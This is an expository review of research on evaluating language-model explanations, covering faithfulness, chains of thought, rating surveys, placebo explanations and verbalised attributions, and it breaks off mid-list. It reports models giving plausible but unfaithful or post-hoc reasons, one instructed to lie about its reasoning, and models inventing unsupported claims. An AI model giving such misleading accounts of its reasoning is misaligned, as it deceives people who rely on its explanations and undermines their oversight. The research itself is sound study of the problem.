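# Testing explanations written by language models: what surveys of people show, and whether the stated reasons drive the answer

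## What it means for an explanation to be plausible, faithful or useful

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, it nearly always produces a fluent reason. Developers also use these models to explain the decisions of other software in plain words. People may rely on such explanations when they decide about a diagnosis, a loan or a job applicant. Some explanations accurately describe what produced the answer, while others sound good but have little to do with it, and readers cannot tell which is which from the style.

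Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with short descriptions of two patients that differ only in the patient's age. A language model reads each description and answers whether the patient has heart disease. Its answer changes from one patient to the other. The change must be due to age, so an accurate explanation of the model's answers has to mention it.

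The second description is a counterfactual, a changed version of an input that researchers use to see whether the answer changes. Age is a driver, something in the input or the model's computation that would change the prediction if it were changed. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) traces the idea to David Hume, who described a cause as something without which the effect would not have occurred, and to the philosopher David Lewis, who later formalised the definition. This definition can miss causes. If age and an abnormal heart trace would each be enough for the diagnosis, changing either one alone doesn't change the answer, so neither looks like a driver.

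Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reports the drivers of the prediction. Usefulness is how much it improves something people do, such as deciding correctly or predicting the model. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose that a model diagnoses heart disease in a 62-year-old man, that it gives the opposite answer once the age in the description becomes 45, and that changes to any other item make no difference. Here is an invented explanation that is only plausible:

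> "His chest pain and the flat ST segment on his heart trace suggest that the heart muscle is short of oxygen."

Many readers would accept this explanation, but neither the pain nor the trace affects the model's answer. A doctor who believed the explanation would wrongly expect the same diagnosis for a 45-year-old with the same symptoms.

> "Token 31 raised the score of the output 'yes' by 2.3 relative to the reference input."

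A token is a word or piece of a word, and token 31 is the age, so this sentence is faithful. The doctor can't know that token 31 is the age, so they can't use the explanation. An engineer might be able to, since usefulness depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that an explanation can track a model's decision process and still be too technical to support a decision.

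> "He has heart disease because the description contains four commas."

Nobody would find this explanation convincing, and it is also false, because the answer stays the same without the commas. But suppose the system gives explanations about punctuation only for its wrong diagnoses. Doctors would soon learn to disregard those diagnoses and would make fewer mistakes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contains the example on which this one is based, a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. The highlighting would help users perform better even though it has nothing to do with how the system decides, so better performance does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

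One kind of usefulness, helping people predict a model's answers, is closely related to faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that reading a faithful explanation should make anyone better at predicting the model's answers to similar inputs, and they found that explanations from current models often have this effect. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's answers, with or without its explanations. Helping people reach the correct diagnosis is a different kind of usefulness, because it depends on whether the model is right as well as on what the explanation reports.

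### Chains of thought, post-hoc explanations and verbalised attributions

A self-explanation is the reasons a language model gives for its own answer. The model can write them before or after the answer, but they can only have affected the answer if they came first.

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes such chains as streams of synthetic text that models emit on the way to answering a complex query. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, gives the order as a formula, with *x* for the input, *t* for the reasoning text and *y* for the answer:

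p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t)

The model first generates the reasoning from the input, then generates the answer from both. The reasoning can therefore influence the answer, but it doesn't have to, because the model still has the input and may produce the answer from that alone. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studies such cases, in which a model has already committed to an answer when it writes out its reasoning. *RFEval* (2026), a set of tests for reasoning models, checks whether the reasoning influences the answer by substituting different reasoning and recording whether the final answer changes.

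A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes after it has given its answer, so it cannot have influenced that answer, though it may still be accurate. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that the explanation comes from a separate, later pass through the network, with the answer already in place, and need not draw on whatever drove the decision. The model could produce a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

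Verbalised attributions explain a different model's decision. They start from feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method. SHAP starts with the model's average prediction, adds the features of the case one at a time, and records how far each moves the expected prediction. It then averages these movements over every possible order of adding the features. If the average predicted risk is 30 per cent and one patient's is 70 per cent, SHAP divides the 40-point difference among age, cholesterol and the other features.

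A verbalised attribution is a language model's description of such scores, or of another model's internal weights. Both the scores and the description can be wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, and that most attributions count as causal effects only under conditions that rarely hold. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A high SHAP score is therefore a reason to suspect that a feature drives the prediction, which a counterfactual test can confirm. Even when the scores are accurate, the language model may omit some, over-interpret others or invent causes, as Herrewijnen and colleagues warn.

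*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares all three kinds of text, and its instructions show the difference. For a post-hoc explanation, the model gives an answer and then one to three sentences of reasoning about it. For a verbalised attribution, a language model takes the sentences and words that an attribution method has marked as important and writes one fluent explanation of why "the model" predicted the answer.

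### Two meanings of "what drives a prediction"

The question of what drove a prediction can mean which changes to the input would have altered the answer, or which internal computation produced it. Comparing the two patients settles only the first question. It shows that age matters to the model, but not how the model uses it. The network might compare age with a threshold, combine it with sex and cholesterol, or match the description to similar cases from its training data. Two models could give identical answers for every patient and still calculate them differently.

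Eftekharizadeh shows why the difference matters for explanations. Suppose a misleading hint in the question is known to change a model's answer, but the model's explanation never mentions the hint. The computation behind the explanation may never have used the hint, or it may have used it and the text left it out. Both possibilities produce the same transcript, so we can't tell which is true by collecting more transcripts.

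Researchers disagree about whether tests on a model's inputs and outputs measure faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure self-consistency, or whether a model "keeps its story straight". They argue that a real faithfulness test would have to examine the model's inner workings, much as a lie detector uses bodily signs that are hard to suppress. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that when changing the input changes the output, this shows that the model's reasoning depends on that input, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects the dependence. It adds that looking inside a model does not make a test robust, and that both kinds of test may be necessary.

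The reply is convincing for many practical purposes. A patient who asks whether her age counted against her is asking about an input, and a counterfactual can answer her. But the objection still holds when someone asks whether a model drew on its own decision process when it wrote the explanation, because that question is about the computation. One way to approach it is to change what the model has stored. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes one such test, which makes a model unlearn the knowledge behind a step of its reasoning and then checks whether the answer changes.

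### Where the distinctions come from

Jacovi and Goldberg's opinion piece argued for distinguishing between the existing terms "plausibility" and "faithfulness". Their example is a judge who receives a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning, a convincing but wrong one may be the worst possible outcome.

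They concluded from this that a test of faithfulness must not use human judgements of an explanation's quality. People cannot see whether an explanation matches the model, since if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Researchers also should not score explanations against the correct answers to the task, because when a model is wrong for bad reasons, a faithful explanation will look bad.

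A model's "true reasoning process" proved harder to define. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rested on three assumptions: that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, and that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. The first assumption in effect merges the two meanings of "drives". Herrewijnen and colleagues object that language models fit none of the three well. The same prompt can yield different answers on different runs, removing a comma can change an answer, and a model may keep giving the same answer from stored knowledge after the relevant words are removed. In the heart-disease illustration, a single changed answer could therefore be chance, so a careful test repeats the comparison.

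Any explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find a case where the explanation doesn't match what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests grading it by giving an explanation credit in proportion to the counterfactual predictions it gets right.

An earlier paper sorted the tests by who takes part in them. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguished three levels:

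- Application-grounded evaluation uses real tasks and the people who do them, such as doctors making diagnoses.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or work out what would have to change for the output to change (counterfactual simulation).
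- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people, only a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains. It suits cases where earlier experiments with people have validated the stand-in.

The levels of evaluation do not correspond to plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness. Choosing the better of two explanations and predicting the model's output are both human-grounded tasks, but only the prediction has a right answer, because it can be checked against the model's actual output. A prediction task can therefore provide evidence about faithfulness, despite Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human judgement, while a rating cannot.

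### People's reports of their own reasons

Psychologists found the same problem in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using general ideas about what plausibly causes what. Such reports are accurate when the real cause is also plausible. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish.

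Later work suggests that people know their own reasons better than the stocking study implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, each with nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had counted. Their reports correlated with the weights inferred from their choices, at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. People also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices. Much of the difference from the stocking study may arise because people knowingly compare these attributes but not positions on a table. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study never tested introspection, because it asked about the causes of a mental process instead of the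 process itself.

### Survey experiments

If people can misreport what influenced them, asking readers whether an explanation helped is a poor way to find out. A survey experiment instead assigns respondents at random to different versions of the material and compares their answers. For example, half might receive a model's diagnosis alone, and half the diagnosis with an explanation.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the material they see. If respondents chose whether to open the explanation, the more careful ones might open it more often, and their better decisions would not be evidence that the text helped. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that, with random assignment, differences between the groups reflect the difference in material plus random noise. The guide also notes that respondents may skim and that effects in a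 survey may not carry over to real life.

Such an experiment varies what readers receive, so it reveals what an explanation does to readers. Finding out what drove the model's answer requires a change to the model or to its input. Research on explanations written by language models uses both approaches, in several kinds of study:

- People rate explanations or choose between them, which measures plausibility.
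- A language model puts another model's attributions or weights into words, and researchers check the wording against the numbers.
- People make decisions with and without explanations, and researchers record their accuracy and their reliance, meaning how often they follow the AI's prediction, whether it is right or wrong.
- An observer predicts the model's answer to a counterfactual, with and without the model's explanation of its original answer.
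- An LLM judge, a language model that rates or predicts in place of a human respondent, takes over the tasks of the people in these studies.
- Researchers change the input, for example by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, and check whether the stated reasons account for what happens to the answer.
- Researchers measure or alter the model's internal computation and compare the results with the reasons in the text.

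## Asking people to rate explanations

The most direct way to test an explanation is to ask people what they think of it. In a rating survey, respondents read a model's output with an explanation and rate how much they agree with statements about it, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings measure how plausible people find the explanation, and sometimes how useful.

In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) used a survey experiment to test whether explanations from a language model could lead shoppers to greener products. In two online studies with 529 people in total, each participant chose one of four instant coffees or one of four hotels in Vienna. Every option came with its own explanation, and participants rated the explanations after choosing.

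### Choosing cases and generating texts

The cases should differ only in what the researchers want to test, or people may respond to the product instead of the text. Halimeh and colleagues paired 46 coffees that had recyclable or otherwise sustainable packaging with 46 similar coffees that did not, and paired 97 certified hotels with 97 similar uncertified ones. Participants ranked the features they wanted, such as a dark roast or a pool. A program then offered each person two options from each group, all matching the same top preferences, and hid brand names, prices and customer ratings.

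Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the explanations during the experiment. The prompt asked for exactly two sentences and at most 50 words. One sentence described how the option matched the person's preferences. For the greener options, the other sentence depended on the participant's randomly assigned group:

- The baseline group read more about the match and nothing about sustainability.
- The plain-disclosure group read a bare statement, for example that a coffee "is also recommended because it uses post-consumer recycled packaging".
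- The framing group read about a benefit, for example that recyclable packaging reduces landfill waste.
- The social-norm group read that many similar customers had chosen the product for its packaging.

### Auditing the texts

Language models don't always follow a prompt, so researchers need to check what respondents will read. Halimeh and colleagues could not check every text in advance, because the model wrote each one during the study. They piloted the set-up with 40 people, and after the main studies they audited the texts before interpreting the results.

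The team excluded six participants whose explanations contained leftovers from the generation process, such as a preamble beginning "Here is a new explanation". GPT-5.2 then classified the 790 explanations that were supposed to mention sustainability, without being given the group each belonged to. The team chose a judge from a different company because language models tend to rate text from their own model family more highly. The judge's label matched the intended type in 99.4 per cent of cases, and it rated the environmental claim as supported by the product data in 99.2 per cent. The other six explanations overstated a real attribute, for example by turning "recyclable" into a promise that the packaging would be recycled.

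Two researchers checked the judge by relabelling a sample of explanations without seeing the intended type or the judge's verdict. They agreed with each other on the type of explanation in 97.5 per cent of 79 cases. One agreed with the judge in 96.2 per cent of them and the other in 98.7 per cent. For the factual support of 59 explanations, all three rates were at least 98 per cent.

The audit's factual check covered only packaging and certification, so it passed social-norm texts that described what other customers had done. The model must have made these descriptions up, because the prompt supplied only the participant's preferences and the item's attributes.

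The other unchecked claim was that the program recommended the coffee because of its recycled packaging. The program scored each coffee only by how well it matched the participant's preferences. Packaging determined which of the two groups a coffee was compared within, but did not affect its score. The packaging was recycled, but that was at most a small part of why the program recommended that coffee. An audit can confirm that every fact in an explanation is true without confirming that any of them led to the output.

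### Choosing what to compare

An average rating means little without another to compare it with. When asked whether the explanations helped them choose, people in the baseline group gave an average of 5.34 out of 7. Plain disclosure raised this by 0.47 points, framing by 0.50 and social norms by 0.40. People picked a greener option 51 per cent of the time in the baseline group, 54 per cent with plain disclosure (a rise small enough to be chance), 69 per cent with framing and 67 per cent with social norms. The ratings therefore didn't show which texts changed people's choices.

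In all three sustainability groups, the greener options also carried a visual badge, which the baseline group never saw, so some of the higher ratings may be due to the badge.

### Wording the statements

Many surveys of recommendation systems draw on a list of seven goals for explanations by the researchers Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, turned each goal into a statement about film recommendations:

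| Goal | What respondents rated: "The text…" |
|---|---|
| Transparency | "helps me to understand what the recommendation is based on" |
| Trust | "helps me to trust the recommendation" |
| Scrutability | "would allow me to give feedback" on how well the system understood my preferences |
| Persuasiveness | "makes me want to watch this movie" |
| Satisfaction | "would improve how easy it is to pick a recommendation" |
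| Effectiveness | "helps me to determine how well I will like this movie" |
| Efficiency | "helps me to decide faster" |

The goals can conflict. A text that makes every film sound wonderful is persuasive, but it will not help people work out which films they would enjoy. Only the transparency statement concerns the reasons for the recommendation. It measures whether people feel they understand those reasons, so someone who confidently believes a false reason would give the statement a 7.

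Limonad, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting the Right LLM for eGov Explanations*, used a longer scale of 24 statements. They asked 128 people to rate four language models' explanations of tax-refund decisions. The explanations covered three situations: an application with missing income statements, one with an unpaid debt of $100, and one that seemed to be stuck. Respondents rated each text for completeness, soundness and causability (how well it conveys causes), and the researchers averaged these three ratings into a "fidelity" score. Clarity, compactness and comprehensibility made up a second score, "interpretability". Other statements measured respondents' trust in language models and their curiosity about the explanation.

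Fidelity here is the respondents' opinion of how well each text matched a reference explanation, not a measure of faithfulness. The researchers could write the reference because they had devised the situations themselves and knew why each application had run into trouble. For most real models, nobody has such a reference. Even with the reference, ratings depended heavily on people's attitude to the technology, and trust in language models accounted for about half of the variation in fidelity scores that the other variables left unexplained. The weakest model scored 4.18, clearly below the other three, whose scores of 4.81 to 4.95 were too close to rank.

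Without a reference, respondents cannot observe whether an explanation is faithful, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg ruled out human judgement as a test of faithfulness. Suppose two models diagnose the same patient with heart disease, one because of his age and the other because of his heart trace, and both cite the trace in the same words. Only the second model's explanation is faithful, but respondents have no reason to rate the two differently, however the survey's statements are worded.

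### Analysing grouped answers

Respondents usually rate several texts each, and several respondents rate the same text. These answers are not independent. Some people give high marks to everything, and some cases are easy to explain. A mixed-effects model allows for both:

rating = β₀ + β₁ · condition + u + v + e

Here β₁ is the effect of the explanation, *u* is how generously this respondent rates, *v* is how highly people rate this case whatever the explanation, and *e* is everything else. Leaving out *u* treats ten ratings from one generous person as ratings from ten people, which makes chance differences look real. Limonad and colleagues similarly analysed their 256 ratings as separate observations, although each respondent had given two.

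The film study of Feng and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They recruited American adults online and asked which popular films they had seen. GPT-4 Turbo then recommended films that they had not. One group received no explanations. Another read generic explanations, which discussed only the recommended film, and a third read contextualised ones, which linked it to films the person had already watched. Of 1,401 people who completed the survey, the researchers excluded almost half for failing attention checks, answering too fast or admitting to random answers. The remaining 759 gave 2,740 sets of ratings, with these averages:

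| Measure | No explanation | Generic | Contextualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, trust, scrutability | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Persuasiveness, satisfaction | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Effectiveness, efficiency, helpfulness | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
| Willingness to watch the film | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

When the researchers compared all the ratings directly, contextualised explanations beat no explanation on all four measures, and generic explanations made people less willing to watch the film. They then fitted a mixed-effects model with a term for each respondent and adjusted for age, viewing habits and other characteristics. Contextualised explanations still raised the first measure by 0.42 points and willingness to watch by 0.28. No other difference remained statistically significant, so the apparent harm from generic explanations could have been due to chance.

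These results show how people received the explanations, but nobody tested whether the similarities mentioned in them had led to the recommendations. The model wrote each explanation after the film had been chosen, and the prompt for the contextualised version told it to highlight the film's appeal to someone with the user's viewing history. Follow-up interviews with 30 participants also showed that many had judged the film and the explanation together, despite instructions to rate only the explanation.

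Average ratings can also mislead, because respondents may not see the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 6 to 7. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinal model, which assumes only that the answers have an order. It also included a term for each case, which the film study lacked.

### How many respondents are enough

Researchers should settle the number of respondents before the survey starts. Suppose that they want to detect a difference of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale on which ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. They accept a 5 per cent risk of declaring a difference when there is none (the significance level), and they want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the power). If each person gives one rating, the number needed in each condition is

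n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · 1.5² / 0.3² ≈ 390

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for the chosen significance level and power. A study with two conditions needs about 780 people, and one with three needs almost 1,200. Detecting a difference of 0.15 points would take four times as many, because the formula squares the difference.

Asking each person for several ratings reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion to the number of ratings, because ratings by the same person tend to be similar. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.5, collecting four from each person lowers the requirement from 390 people to about 245. It would fall to 98 if the ratings were uncorrelated. Feng and colleagues had about 253 people per condition, who gave an average of 3.6 ratings each, so on these assumptions their study could just about detect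 a difference of 0.3 points. Their estimate for persuasiveness and satisfaction was 0.17, which is too small for a study of that size to confirm or rule out.

Larger effects can be detected with fewer people. Halimeh and colleagues planned for about 65 people per condition in each study to detect a rise in greener choices from 50 to 71 per cent. But more respondents cannot make up for too few cases. If a thousand people rated the same three tax-refund situations, we still wouldn't know whether the result holds for a fourth.

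### Experts before and after seeing explanations

Some surveys compare the same people's opinions before and after they read explanations. Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024), in *Is Explanation All You Need?*, asked 15 AI researchers how useful and trustworthy a system would be if it explained why it had classified a post as abusive. The researchers then spent up to an hour judging such explanations written by four language models and answered again. Their usefulness ratings fell by 48 per cent on average and their trustworthiness ratings by 64 per cent.

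The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models, among them FLAN-T5 and Llama 2, are far weaker than current ones. It also had no control group. The first question concerned explanations in general and the last came after an hour of specific examples, so the fall measures disappointment more than the effect of an explanation on a reader. The experts often disagreed with one another, with an agreement score of 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also rejected 39 per cent of the reference explanations that the researchers treated as correct.

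When asked what makes a good explanation, 11 of the 15 experts wanted it to be coherent with human reasoning, and only three with the model's reasoning. This finding doesn't depend on the quality of the models. If other respondents share this preference, a model that reasons in an unfamiliar way will get lower ratings for describing its reasoning accurately than for inventing a more familiar explanation.

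### Empty explanations as placebos

People may respond to the presence of an explanation and pay little attention to its content. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed when given no reason, and 94 per cent agreed when told the researcher was in a rush. Almost as many, 93 per cent, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

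Eiband and colleagues tried the same idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. They asked 30 people to choose meals for their mother, who dislikes salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanation, ten read real explanations, and ten read placebic ones, such as a statement that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four people in each of the other two groups did. Trust ratings were also similar for real and placebic explanations. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, but the researchers point out that a comparison with no explanation can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of having some text to read.

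Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a larger study in which 189 people practised choosing the age at which fictional Americans should claim their state pension to get the most money. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebic ones, for example that claiming at 70 pays the most in the long run. A third saw informative ones, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves. When tested without help, people who had seen informative explanations were off by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 for placebic explanations and 2.9 for none. Yet the average satisfaction ratings that the two groups with explanations gave the AI agent were within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

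People rated the informative texts slightly higher when asked whether the explanations had helped them, but this difference may have been due to chance. With 63 people per group and a standard deviation of 1.5, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.75 points or more. Statements about what people learned may therefore be more useful than statements about satisfaction, but a larger study would be needed to confirm this.

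An empty sentence is a weak placebo because it is easy to recognise and lacks the detail and fluency of a language model's text. Lukassen and colleagues used a stricter placebo, explanations that the model had written for other cases. Readers became more confident whether the explanation was written for the case in front of them or for another one, but neither kind made them more accurate. The readers were also language models, so the result still needs testing with people.

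Placebic explanations don't always improve ratings. In the pension study, people given placebic explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than people given none. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, only about half of the experiments that compared explanations with none or with random ones found that explanations increased trust. Researchers therefore have to include a placebo group and measure the placebo effect, rather than subtract a standard amount from their ratings.

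### Whether readers can recognise a faithful explanation

To test fairly whether people can tell which explanation reports what drove an answer, a study would show them two equally fluent and plausible explanations of the same answer, only one of which does. None of the studies described here did this with a language model's explanations, though several came close.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, studied trust in programs that label tweets as offensive or not. They highlighted the four words that mattered most to the program for some participants, and four random words for others. Given only the four important words, the programs repeated their original decision in at least 97 per cent of cases, compared with 72 to 77 per cent for random words. Random highlights reduced trust both in a program that was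 right 76 per cent of the time and in one that was right 97 per cent of the time. Faithful highlights, which showed the important words, reduced trust only in the more accurate program. People may have been reacting to plausibility, because they noticed that random words made no sense as reasons. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found such a reaction in an image-classification task, where people underestimated a system's accuracy if its explanations made little sense to humans.

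In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), participants read explanations written by language models and trusted answers less when the researchers had told the model to lie about its reasoning. But the researchers assumed, without checking, that the model's ordinary explanations were accurate, so the result may show only that people can detect an explanation written to deceive. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's guesses about which Eurovision songs had won. These people were less likely to follow the AI than people who got no explanation. The study had no group that read faithful explanations, so we can't tell whether people noticed anything wrong with the unfaithful ones.

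*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) gives the most direct evidence on whether people can see which parts of a chain of thought influence later parts. The researchers took solutions to simple maths problems by two reasoning models, deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the next sentence again. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced the original. Then 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions, each time choosing which of four sentences had this influence. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct only 40 per cent of the time.

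One of the study's questions suggests a reason for the low scores. James runs 60-metre sprints, and the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer for which earlier sentence this depends on was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model began its next sentence differently. A more natural guess is an earlier sentence that gives the same length, but deleting that one changed nothing, presumably because the problem itself still contained the number. Participants may have looked for the source of the information, while the test measured what changed the wording that came next. The study shows that readers are poor at predicting the effect of deleting a sentence. It didn't test whether they can tell if the reasons in an explanation drove the final answer.

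## When a language model puts another model's reasons into words

In most of the rating studies, people judged explanations that nobody had compared with the model's reasons. Verbalised attributions make that comparison easier, because one model makes the prediction and another writes the explanation. Researchers can read the factors that drove the prediction from the first model, or estimate them, and then check whether the explanation matches.

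In *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention*, Leng, Liu and Ruiz (2026) designed a restaurant recommender whose reasons a language model could put into words. They trained it on Yelp reviews, had a language model describe its internal weights, and tested the resulting texts in a survey experiment with 1,363 people.

### How the recommender exposes its reasons

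The recommender predicts how many stars a user would give a restaurant. It treats two restaurants as neighbours if, for example, they are close together, share customers or serve the same cuisine. It builds a numerical description of each restaurant by taking a weighted average of the descriptions of that restaurant's neighbours. Leng and colleagues call these weights neighbour importance. They are a kind of attention weight, a number a network computes to set how much each item counts.

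The weights start from a score for each neighbour. In simplified form, the score of neighbour *l* for restaurant *j* is

s(l, j) = a · x(j) + b · x(l)

Here *x* lists a restaurant's attributes, such as outdoor seating, and *a* and *b* are coefficients that the model learned in training. Leng and colleagues call the coefficients feature relevance. The program shrinks negative scores and then converts all of them into weights that add up to 1:

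w(l, j) = exp(s(l, j)) / Σ exp(s(m, j)), summed over all neighbours *m*

Suppose three neighbours have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the coefficient in *b* for outdoor seating is 1, giving the second neighbour outdoor seating raises its score to 2, and the first two neighbours then have weights of 0.47 each. Anyone with the coefficients can work this out, which is rarely possible in a neural network. The readable version is somewhat less accurate, with a typical error of 1.21 stars in Ontario, compared with 1.13 for a version with more complex scoring, but the coefficients in the more complex version no longer had a direct meaning.

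The readable part is only one stage of the calculation. The program passes the weighted average through further layers, adds other information about the restaurant, and combines the result with a description of the user. A large weight shows that a neighbour contributed a lot to the average, but not that it raised the predicted rating. If two neighbours have almost identical descriptions, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the result.

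For reasons like this, researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a model's output. Leng and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and do not present their weights as causal explanations. They found that removing the learned weights from the whole model increased its error in Ontario from 1.21 to 1.26 stars, so the weights matter on average. They would have to remove a single neighbour and recompute the predicted rating to find out whether that neighbour drove a particular recommendation.

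### From weights to sentences

The program picks up to three restaurants that the user rated highly and that have large weights as neighbours of the recommended one. It then ranks features by how much they contributed to the neighbours' scores and keeps the top few. The ranking ignores direction, so a feature that lowered a neighbour's score can rank as high as one that raised it. The prompt to the language model describes all the selected features as "highly relevant features".

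The prompt also leaves out half of the recommender. The published version, *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention*, states that the weights and coefficients for users never reach the language model. On Yelp, the recommender also averages over a user's friends, but the explanation cannot mention them, however much they affected the prediction.

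GPT-4o then writes the explanation in four steps:

1. It lists the restaurants and features that it will cite, on a line headed "EVIDENCE USED", and writes several short plans for the explanation.
2. The program discards any plan that cites a restaurant or feature outside the selected evidence.
3. The language model plays a fan of each neighbouring restaurant and scores the remaining plans on six qualities, the same ones as in the film survey except scrutability. A fan's scores count in proportion to the neighbour's weight.
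4. The language model turns the best plan into several explanations, each with its own evidence line. The program filters and scores these in the same way, deletes the line and displays the winner.

Leng and colleagues weighted the six qualities unequally, based on a pilot study of what made people engage with recommendations. Persuasiveness and trust predicted willingness to click much better than transparency did, with coefficients of 0.31 and 0.25, compared with 0.08. The selection therefore favours drafts that are likely to win people over, although all the drafts must draw on the same evidence.

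Leng and colleagues call the result a parameter-grounded explanation. They require the text to depend only on the recommender's weights and coefficients and on the attributes of the recommended restaurant and the selected neighbours. The language model's wording may vary at random, but two recommendations with identical evidence must have the same chance of producing any given text. The definition doesn't guarantee that the text reports the evidence correctly, since a program that always printed "We think you'll love it" would also satisfy it.

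### Contextual misattribution

Language models can mix up the facts they receive. If a prompt describes several similar restaurants, the model may say that one has outdoor seating when only another does. Leng and colleagues call this contextual misattribution. They measured it with explanations for 102 highly rated restaurants in Ontario. Three annotators flagged every explanation containing a statement that the prompt contradicted or did not support.

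The annotators flagged 24.24 per cent of the explanations GPT-4o wrote from an ordinary prompt, and 9.8 per cent of those it wrote with the evidence checklist and the scoring of drafts. If each figure comes from about 100 texts, the true fall could plausibly be between 4 and 25 percentage points. The figures are from the working paper; the published abstract reports a substantial reduction but gives no number.

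About one explanation in ten still contained an error, perhaps partly because the checklist tests whether each restaurant and each feature is on the list, but not whether the feature belongs to that restaurant. If the language model says that one listed restaurant has the outdoor seating of another, the text still passes.

Like the audit of the coffee explanations, this one checked facts but not faithfulness. The annotators would also have needed the weights and coefficients to catch a text that gave the wrong feature as the main reason.

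### The restaurant experiment

Leng and colleagues recruited 1,900 people and asked them to answer on behalf of their closest friend. The researchers hoped that this would reduce the temptation to give answers that look good, and would help people to apply one set of preferences consistently. Each participant answered a few questions about the friend's tastes, then read about two restaurants that the friend had supposedly liked and one that the platform recommended. The friend's tastes determined which of six restaurants appeared, and chance determined the explanation:

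- One group received no explanation.
- The similar-restaurants group read that the recommended restaurant closely resembled the two that the friend liked.
- The social group read that people with similar tastes, such as the friend's own friends, favoured restaurants of this kind.
- The SHAP group read a text about the three features with the largest positive SHAP values.
- The last group read the parameter-grounded explanation.

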